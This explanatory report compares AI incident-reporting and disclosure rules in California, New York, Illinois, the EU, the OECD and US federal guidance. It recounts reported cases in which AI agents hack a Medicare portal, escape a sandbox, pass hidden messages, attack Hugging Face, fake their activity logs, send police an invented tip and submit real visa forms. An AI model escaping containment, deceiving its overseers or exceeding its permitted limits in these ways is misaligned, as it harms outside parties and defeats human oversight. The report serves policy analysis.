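# AI incident reports and pre-release disclosure, compared with earlier technologies

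## What incident reports and pre-release disclosures are

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits. Pre-release disclosure is anything a developer tells or shows outsiders about a new AI model before releasing it. Since 2023, governments have sought both, mainly from frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models).

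OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has done both. On 10 September 2026 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, about a break-in. As Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts, an OpenAI agent (a model that works through a task on a computer by itself) was researching medical spending in June when it hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI also works with a small US government centre whose scientists examine models before release, as do Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

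The email described an event that had happened at a particular place and on a particular date, 19 June in Australia, and Services Australia could check the account against its own servers. Examiners of an unreleased model assess a future risk, and their findings are conditional. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which the company published two days before it released its model GPT-6 Astra, is typical. It states that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A single attack could confirm this, but a year without one could not refute it, since the safeguards might have held or nobody might have tried.

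Sometimes testing for a risk causes an incident. On 28 July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models. In ten of the runs an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, in configurations that neither company sells.

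Disclosure also varies in depth. A system card is a developer's published document on a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, summarises the main points and refers readers to the full card. OpenAI reports some unflattering findings, including that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Still, the developer chooses the tests and writes the text. Test access goes further because it lets a government or another outside body examine the model directly. Neither is pre-market approval, which bars the sale of a product until an authority permits it.

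### The public bodies

The US centre that examines unreleased models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the department dropped "safety" from the name in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The U.S. Department of Commerce explains that the latest name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. US federal documents therefore now use "super intelligence", or SI, where others use AI. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the statutory definition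 of AI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The centre is also to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. None of the listed tasks gives it the power to delay or block a model's release.

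The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar testing, also by agreement with developers. It has published a report on the July incident and a September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. Two other bodies work under statutes that bind developers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI.

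### Four flows of information

Information about an incident or a new model can pass from a developer to an authority, an affected party, or another developer, and from an authority to the public. The Medicare case shows why it is worth distinguishing these flows, which are easy to confuse.

OpenAI emailed the affected party, an Australian government agency, but the message went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later in a daily sweep. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in only nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had been slow: "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). He was right about that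 delay, but the further nine days arose inside his own government. Information Age reconstructed them from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request.

Anthropic made its October disclosures to police, US officials and the public over three days. One of its Claude models had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, and agents under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and US officials the next day, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). On 9 October it gave details to the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit for AI, and published a report. The report did not name the outside organisations because some had asked it not to, according to NDTV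 Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. A police press release made Philadelphia's involvement public, and a State Department spokesman confirmed the number of visa applications.

A filed report goes to an authority and may stay confidential, while a published report is one anyone can read. A published report may come from an authority or directly from the developer, and it need not contain the same facts as the filed report.

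The parties affected by an incident have the most urgent need to know about it, and they are often outside the AI industry. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October 2026, of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation. By its count, about half of those incidents reached an outside party. The author is an executive of the security company Mitiga, which stands to gain customers if companies worry about such incidents, so his own higher tally of over 80 deserves more caution than the count of company disclosures. He points out that federal guidance on such incidents mainly addresses the organisations that train and evaluate agents, and that the victims he lists were doing neither when the agents reached them. This complaint does not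 depend on either count.

Developers share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which works with CAISI, is not a member. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways to defeat their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it gives no example that outsiders could check.

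### Reporting, sharing and response

The same brief, from May 2026, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response. The Forum defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. It goes in one direction, follows a specific event, and is usually required by a law or an order. Information sharing is continuous and generally voluntary, goes in several directions, and mostly takes place before anything has gone wrong. Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering.

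OpenAI's email to Services Australia was hardly an incident report by that strict definition, since it went to the victim's public tip line. People ordinarily use the phrase more broadly, to include notices to victims and accounts for the public.

The Forum keeps sharing and reporting apart for practical reasons. If telling a competitor about a flaw could trigger a legal duty to report it, companies would tell competitors less. And if the law made every anomaly reportable, the serious reports would be hard to pick out among the trivial ones. The Forum concludes that near misses (events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not) generally belong in voluntary sharing.

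That conclusion suits the Forum's members, who are among the companies that would have to file the reports. The worry about noise is fair, but who gets to see the near misses is still undecided. If only six developers see them, no regulator can notice that several companies keep narrowly avoiding the same failure. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues for collecting near misses because they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. The federal guidance of 16 October 2026, from NIST and two security agencies, asks but does not require developers to share near misses as well as incidents with the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

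Companies find it difficult to be candid in both incident reports and pre-release disclosures. A useful account records which safeguard failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value the same details. A company's lawyers may well prefer to leave some of them out.

Incident response needs people who can act on reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a mechanism for receiving reports does not provide that capacity, and the unread email in Canberra is a small example. Existing procedures may also suit AI incidents poorly because they were written for attacks on computer systems, and a technically secure AI system can still cause harm by making a wrong decision. NIST is considering separate guidance for harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response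 Road Map*.

### Five marks of an institution

A developer that reports an incident this year may choose not to next year. Five criteria help distinguish an institution from such a habit: the practice is compulsory, it has a standing body, that body is funded, it is independent of those it oversees, and its output is public. Most cases, including CAISSI, meet some of these criteria and only partly meet others.

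CAISSI's agreements with developers are voluntary, like the safety commitments that leading AI companies made under President Biden. It is less clear whether incident notification is voluntary. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying the authorities and repairing the harm "is not optional", but, as PJ Media observes, it named no penalty for staying silent. The federal guidance issued a week later is entirely voluntary. A White House demand influences companies that want its goodwill, but it is much weaker than a statute with fines.

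The centre counts as a standing body because it has outlived a change of president and two changes of name. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), its director lost the job in April 2026 within days of getting it, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director. The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

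The centre's independence is in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an earlier account of a plan to move three senior officials there. Both stories rely on unnamed sources. The standard is independence from developers, so reporting to the White House does not breach it directly, but critics fear it will do so indirectly if political staff soften findings to please the industry. Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. If they are right, the centre may lose some independence as it gains funding.

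CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August, when members of Congress began asking why. UK AISI does better on publishing, since it released an account of its own July incident. But that incident makes it harder to rate the institute as independent, because it was investigating a test it had run itself.

The marks measure how firmly a practice is established, not how useful it is, since a compulsory and well-funded public register could still fill up with trivial reports.

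### Four dates for comparing technologies

Makers and operators of railways, aircraft, medicines and other earlier technologies also came to have duties to report accidents or to disclose information before sale. Four dates make it possible to compare how quickly these duties developed with the pace for AI: the first commercial use, the first widely noticed disaster, the first compulsory duty to report or disclose, and the first regular government publication.

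Two of these terms are meant strictly. "Compulsory" excludes voluntary schemes, however detailed, such as the October guidance. "Regular" excludes a one-time release made on request, such as the Medicare papers in the Australian parliament.

The time between a disaster and the legal duty to report incidents roughly measures how quickly lawmakers reacted. Counting from first commercial use also includes the earlier years when the technology was in use but nobody had to report anything. The two counts can differ by decades if a technology was on sale long before its first notorious accident.

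The main dates for AI so far:

- July 2023: Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- November 2023: The British and US governments announce AI safety institutes.
- March 2025: Members of the Frontier Model Forum agree to share safety information.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 10 September 2026: OpenAI notifies Services Australia of the Medicare break-in.
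- 9 October 2026: The Super Intelligence Force tells developers that they must disclose incidents.
- 16 October 2026: Three US agencies publish voluntary guidance on incidents.
- 3 December 2026: TechRadar publishes a count of roughly 30 incident accounts from four developers.

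## What counts as an AI incident

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California officials said state law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, although lawyers disagree about whether EU law required it to. Most legal definitions of an AI incident depend on how much harm an event causes, and this attack caused little harm of the kinds these laws list.

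### The breach of Hugging Face

The attack resulted from an OpenAI test of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, OpenAI's researchers turned off the filters that block such activity in its products. They confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment that should have had no internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released, according to an Institute for Law & AI commentary that Lawfare first published.

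The agents got out of the sandbox. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 of them found a message board where agents left each other secret messages, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face's servers. They were apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which matters under California's law. The attack compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure but injured nobody. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

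### California's critical safety incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
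- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, committing a cyberattack or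 an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The statute excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere, from lawful federal activity, and from other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Under two of these provisions, a stolen or out-of-control model becomes reportable only once it has hurt someone. Deception is reportable even if no one has been harmed, as long as the model deceives its developer and demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe.

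An earlier draft of SB 53 covered more incidents. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, also had a broader definition. It could count the theft of a model's weights or a model's autonomous misbehaviour as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He has an interest in making that claim, but the bill's text provides reasonable support for it.

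The boundary of the deception provision is hard to draw. KQED describes a test in April of an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. A researcher asked the model to escape from a closed-off computer system and send a message once it was out. The model did that, then went on to reach the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. If the model had deceived its developer while doing so, officials would have had to decide whether the test was still "designed to elicit" that behavior.

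The law also covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must report critical safety incidents, but some of the law's other duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold when the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reviewed the law. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, although they were far easier to hijack than comparable American models in US government tests. Two models could therefore cause the same injury and only one developer would have to report it. From 2027, the state's technology department must write an annual report to inform any change to the thresholds.

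### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both use essentially California's definition of a critical safety incident but give developers less time to report one, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 defined an incident differently. It covered the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law into line with California's. The theft of a model would have been easier to report under the earlier text, which did not require an injury.

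In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise the New York law for basing its coverage on training resources. They would base it instead on how autonomously a system acts, where it is deployed and what tools it can use. An agent built on a small, freely available model may have more opportunity to cause harm than a much larger model that only answers questions.

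### The EU's serious incident

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
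- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that an AI system causes by influencing a human decision. *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy*, an explainer in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, gives the example of someone who relies on a faulty AI output and takes an action that does serious harm. The company must then assess the connection between the system and the harm.

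The provision on fundamental rights may be wider than it looks, because it does not require the infringement to be serious and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. An agent that unlawfully exposed medical records might therefore cause a serious incident in the EU without injuring anyone, but the same event would probably fall below California's threshold.

The Act uses this definition for two reporting duties. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use in hiring, report to national authorities. Under Article 55, frontier developers, who build the most powerful general-purpose models, report to the AI Office.

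The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers high-risk systems and describes reporting partly as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. It explains some of the vaguer terms in the Act's definition of an incident. For environmental harm, as the law firm Freshfields summarises the draft, companies should consider the environment's original condition and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage. Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), says that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised it for the resulting confusion.

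The Commission has read the definition more widely for general-purpose models. Fischer and Presta note that its guidelines, which are not binding, count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI signed in 2025, also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. On this reading, a breach can be reportable before anyone has shown that it caused one of the four harms in the Act.

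Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code mentions near misses but the Act does not. A company that has signed the Code must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. Its report on a serious incident must also include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the Code does not require a report about a near miss alone, so the AI Office may learn of a series of near misses only after a serious incident.

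Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one event. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the draft guidance for high-risk systems for assuming that one system fails on one occasion. It cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that pushed up prices by reacting to each other. They did not explicitly coordinate, and none of them had to malfunction. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents but was easier to attribute, because they all belonged to one company.

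### The OECD's incident and hazard

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published its definitions in 2024 to help countries compare their records. They impose no duty on developers. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly leads to harm. The kinds of harm resemble those in the AI Act, but the OECD sets a lower bar:

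- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

These harms do not have to be serious or irreversible. The OECD has separate terms for worse events, including "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

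An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, and can also include dangerous conditions in which nothing has yet come close to going wrong. The European Commission says it wants its reporting rules to align with the OECD's work on incidents, but the AI Act has no equivalent of a hazard.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses "incident" for both harmful events and near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. A database using this definition would record more incidents than one using the OECD's, even if both contained the same events.

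### The US federal control incident

The guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 defines a control incident as one or more AI agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. These limits can be explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, as long as they define the agents' task or preserve human oversight. The definition does not depend on the harm caused, and Hoefer notes that such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer.

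"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. According to the National Law Review, the agencies treat an agent as instructed if it obeys a prompt injection (a command an attacker planted in material the agent reads) or if someone deliberately built a hidden behaviour into the model. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers on its own initiative.

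The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised use of physical machinery, so an incident need not involve hacking. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The press release from the NSA (2026), one of the three agencies, describes the term slightly differently, as agents taking significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its monitoring and was stopped before it reached anything else might meet the guidance's definition but not this one. The guidance is the better authority, but a company that read only the press release could reasonably report fewer incidents.

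### Four events compared

The visa applications of 2026 are a good test of what counts as an AI incident because they caused so little damage. Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

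The other real event is the Hugging Face breach. Two invented events show how the definitions apply to other kinds of cases. In one, an outsider steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is injured. In the other, an agent disables a hospital's records for two hours without being told to, and no patient is harmed. The table assumes that all four models exceed California's computing threshold and, for the AI Act, that the hospital is in the EU. It does not address whether the AI Act covers models under test.

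| Event | California's SB 53 (New York and Illinois similar from 2027) | EU AI Act | OECD | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No, according to state officials; arguable because of the faked logs | Doubtful on the text; yes on the Commission's wider reading | Incident, if compromised servers count as harm to property | Control incident and cybersecurity incident |
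| 20 visa applications | No: no injury and no sign that the model deceived Anthropic | Probably not: none of the listed harms | Hazard at most | Control incident, if the actions were "significant" |
| Theft of weights, no injury | No | Doubtful on the text; yes on the Commission's wider reading | Probably a hazard, since the thief could misuse the model | Cybersecurity incident only, because a person directed the theft |
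| Hospital records disabled for two hours | No | Probably not: serious, perhaps, but not irreversible | Incident | Control incident |

The hospital case shows how much a harm-based definition depends on luck. If a patient had received the wrong drug because a doctor could not open the records, the developer might have had to report a critical safety incident in California and a serious incident in the EU, even though the agent would have done exactly the same thing. An engineer trying to prevent a recurrence would learn almost the same amount from both versions.

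The federal definition covers three of the four events, more than any of the binding laws clearly covers, but no developer has to report anything under it. It leaves out the stolen weights because its purpose is to identify agents that exceed their instructions. A government that relied only on reports of control incidents would have to learn about thefts through its cybersecurity rules.

### Why California and the EU heard different things

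On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state legislative hearing that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His claim is easy to defend under most of the law's definition of an incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody. No public account suggests that anyone stole OpenAI's weights in the attack or that the damage came anywhere near $1 billion.

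The deception provision is harder to rule out, because agents that fake their activity logs look very much like models using deceptive techniques to subvert their developer's monitoring. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Mission Local overstates the exception when it describes the law as limited to incidents that happen outside an evaluation. The state would still have to find that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement.

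Snow may not have known about the logs, since the research nonprofit METR published that finding in late August, about two weeks after he spoke. In September the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That statement describes the law's purpose fairly, but it does not answer the question about deception.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents, by which it means conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would fit the Hugging Face breach well, but it would probably not cover the visa applications, because the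 model used a public form and, as far as the State Department has said, obtained nothing confidential.

In the EU, OpenAI had good reasons to notify the authorities even if it was unsure whether the law required it, because a company risks more by missing a required report than by filing an unnecessary one. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as incidents, and the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. The Code of Practice also says that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

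Hennis makes a similar argument about another event, in which OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in the spring of 2026. OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the Commission, which confirmed the filing in September without naming the provision that applied. Nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running, and Hennis could find no published account of a rights violation. His business sells AI compliance training, which gives him a commercial reason to dwell on difficult filings, but his comparison with the four harms in Article 3(49) is easy to check. The comparison suggests that companies sometimes report events the Act does not clearly cover, so OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face is weak evidence that the law required one.

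### Does the AI Act cover models under test?

Even an event that causes one of the listed harms may fall outside the AI Act if it happens before a model's release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think this exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. The AI Office appears to disagree, since it has asked developers about the environments in which they run their models.

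The plain wording of the exemption supports the lawyers, because OpenAI was running an internal evaluation and one of the models involved had not been released. The exemption also has a sensible purpose, which is to let developers experiment without treating every prototype as a product.

The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The word "development" would have much less effect if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But Article 55 might cover a model's development only once the model is on sale, and the guidelines cannot override the Act.

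The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". The Act uses this phrase for planned tests that developers run outside a laboratory to gather data and check that a system complies with the rules. Agents that escape a laboratory test and attack another company are acting in the real world, but their escape does not fit neatly into this category.

The other model in the attack may provide a better argument against the exemption. The Institute for Law & AI commentary describes only one of the two models as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the test of that model took place after its release, and the exemption would not obviously apply. OpenAI could reply that the tested version, with its filters off, was never on the market.

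Commentators disagree about whether the breach was reportable under the Act. Fischer and Presta say that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably would not cover it, because it led to none of the four listed harms. The Lawfare article they link to for this, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), is a poor authority for that view, because its description says that the incident "was reportable under the EU AI Act, but future incidents may not be".

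Because a mixture of models was involved, this breach could be reportable while a very similar one is not. If agents running only on an unreleased model did the same thing, their developer would have a much stronger claim to the exemption. The text seems to support the lawyers' reading for models that have never been on the market, and the Commission's reading for models already on sale. The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so the courts have had little time to settle the matter.

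### Wide and narrow definitions

The think tank GovAI wants the law to cover both near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves, not through existing reporting duties.

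A wide definition of an incident brings in more reports to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists uses for reports, including preventing recurrences, discovering new risks, evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurance. Near misses are especially useful for evaluating safeguards because they can show which safeguard worked after the others had failed. An article in Independent Australia proposes that Australia's AI Safety Institute keep a register of near misses, publish recurring lessons and alert other regulators when a pattern spreads from one sector to another.

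They can also give earlier warning. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may adopt ineffective rules if they act before they understand a risk but may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 was supposed to ease this dilemma by generating evidence, but it can't generate much evidence about breakouts if none of them has to be reported. By the end of November 2026, according to Fischer and Presta, no known breakout had clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

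One argument against counting near misses as incidents is the volume of reports. An agent under test may attempt thousands of forbidden actions, and the sandbox may block all of them. If each attempt were a near miss, a regulator would receive a mass of reports about safeguards that worked. The Frontier Model Forum has raised this concern. The federal guidance requires a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent" risk, but this only partly reduces the problem, because two engineers could easily disagree about whether a blocked action came close enough.

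That uncertainty matters more when a mistake carries a penalty. A large developer in California faces a fine of up to $1 million for each failure to report, so it needs to know in advance which events count. Broad reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than a careless one, and it may have to hand over documents that a plaintiff could use against it. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

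The argument about volume is much weaker for events that affect outsiders. A state office could handle all of the roughly 30 company accounts that TechRadar counted. A narrow definition can also be hard to apply, as with California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk". A duty to report whenever an agent enters an outside organisation's systems without permission would be wider and much easier to follow.

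There is a good case for making that kind of event reportable now, even if the model was under test and nobody was hurt. The case for compulsory near-miss reports is less settled, because nobody has yet shown how to distinguish a near miss from a safeguard working as intended. Confidential reports with some protection from liability would be an easier way to find out than fines.

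## Who must be told, and how soon

A developer with a reportable incident also faces a deadline. California allows 15 days, and from January 2027 New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and a voluntary code sets specific time limits for doing so.

### The duties compared

The state rules in this table apply to critical safety incidents, and the EU rules to serious incidents.

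| Rule | Who reports | To whom | By when | Counted from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovering the incident | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
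| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | As in New York |
| All three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Discovering the risk | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
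| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that have signed it | As under Article 55 | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | For the first report, becoming aware of the incident | None of its own |

The state entries are based on the statutes themselves, which are the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the Californian law as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Code's deadlines come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The EU delayed enforcement by a year to give companies time to work with the AI Office, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

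The Code's deadlines are not directly binding. Developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55, or they may use another method. A company that has not signed the Code must still report without undue delay, and it would have to persuade the AI Office that its interpretation of "undue" is reasonable.

In the three states, every company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report, but under these laws only large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) can be fined for failing to do so. Those fines are small by European standards. A company with $10 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of $300 million, 100 times the highest state penalty for a single violation.

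### When the deadline starts to run

California's SB 53 counts its 15-day reporting deadline from "discovering the critical safety incident" but does not define discovery. Suppose an engineer notices that a model has been hiding its activity, and the company's lawyers take two weeks to decide that this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", as the law's deception provision requires. The company could argue that it discovered a critical safety incident only when the lawyers decided.

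New York's law leaves less room for this argument, because the report is due within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The law gives two starting points for the deadline, joined by "or", and does not specify which applies. A court would probably apply the earlier one, because the reasonable-belief rule would otherwise achieve very little. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

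New York nearly adopted California's rule. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislators won a 72-hour deadline and a lower standard of certainty, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, the law firm Fisher Phillips lists the 72-hour limit among the most contentious points in the negotiations. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, and Illinois followed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

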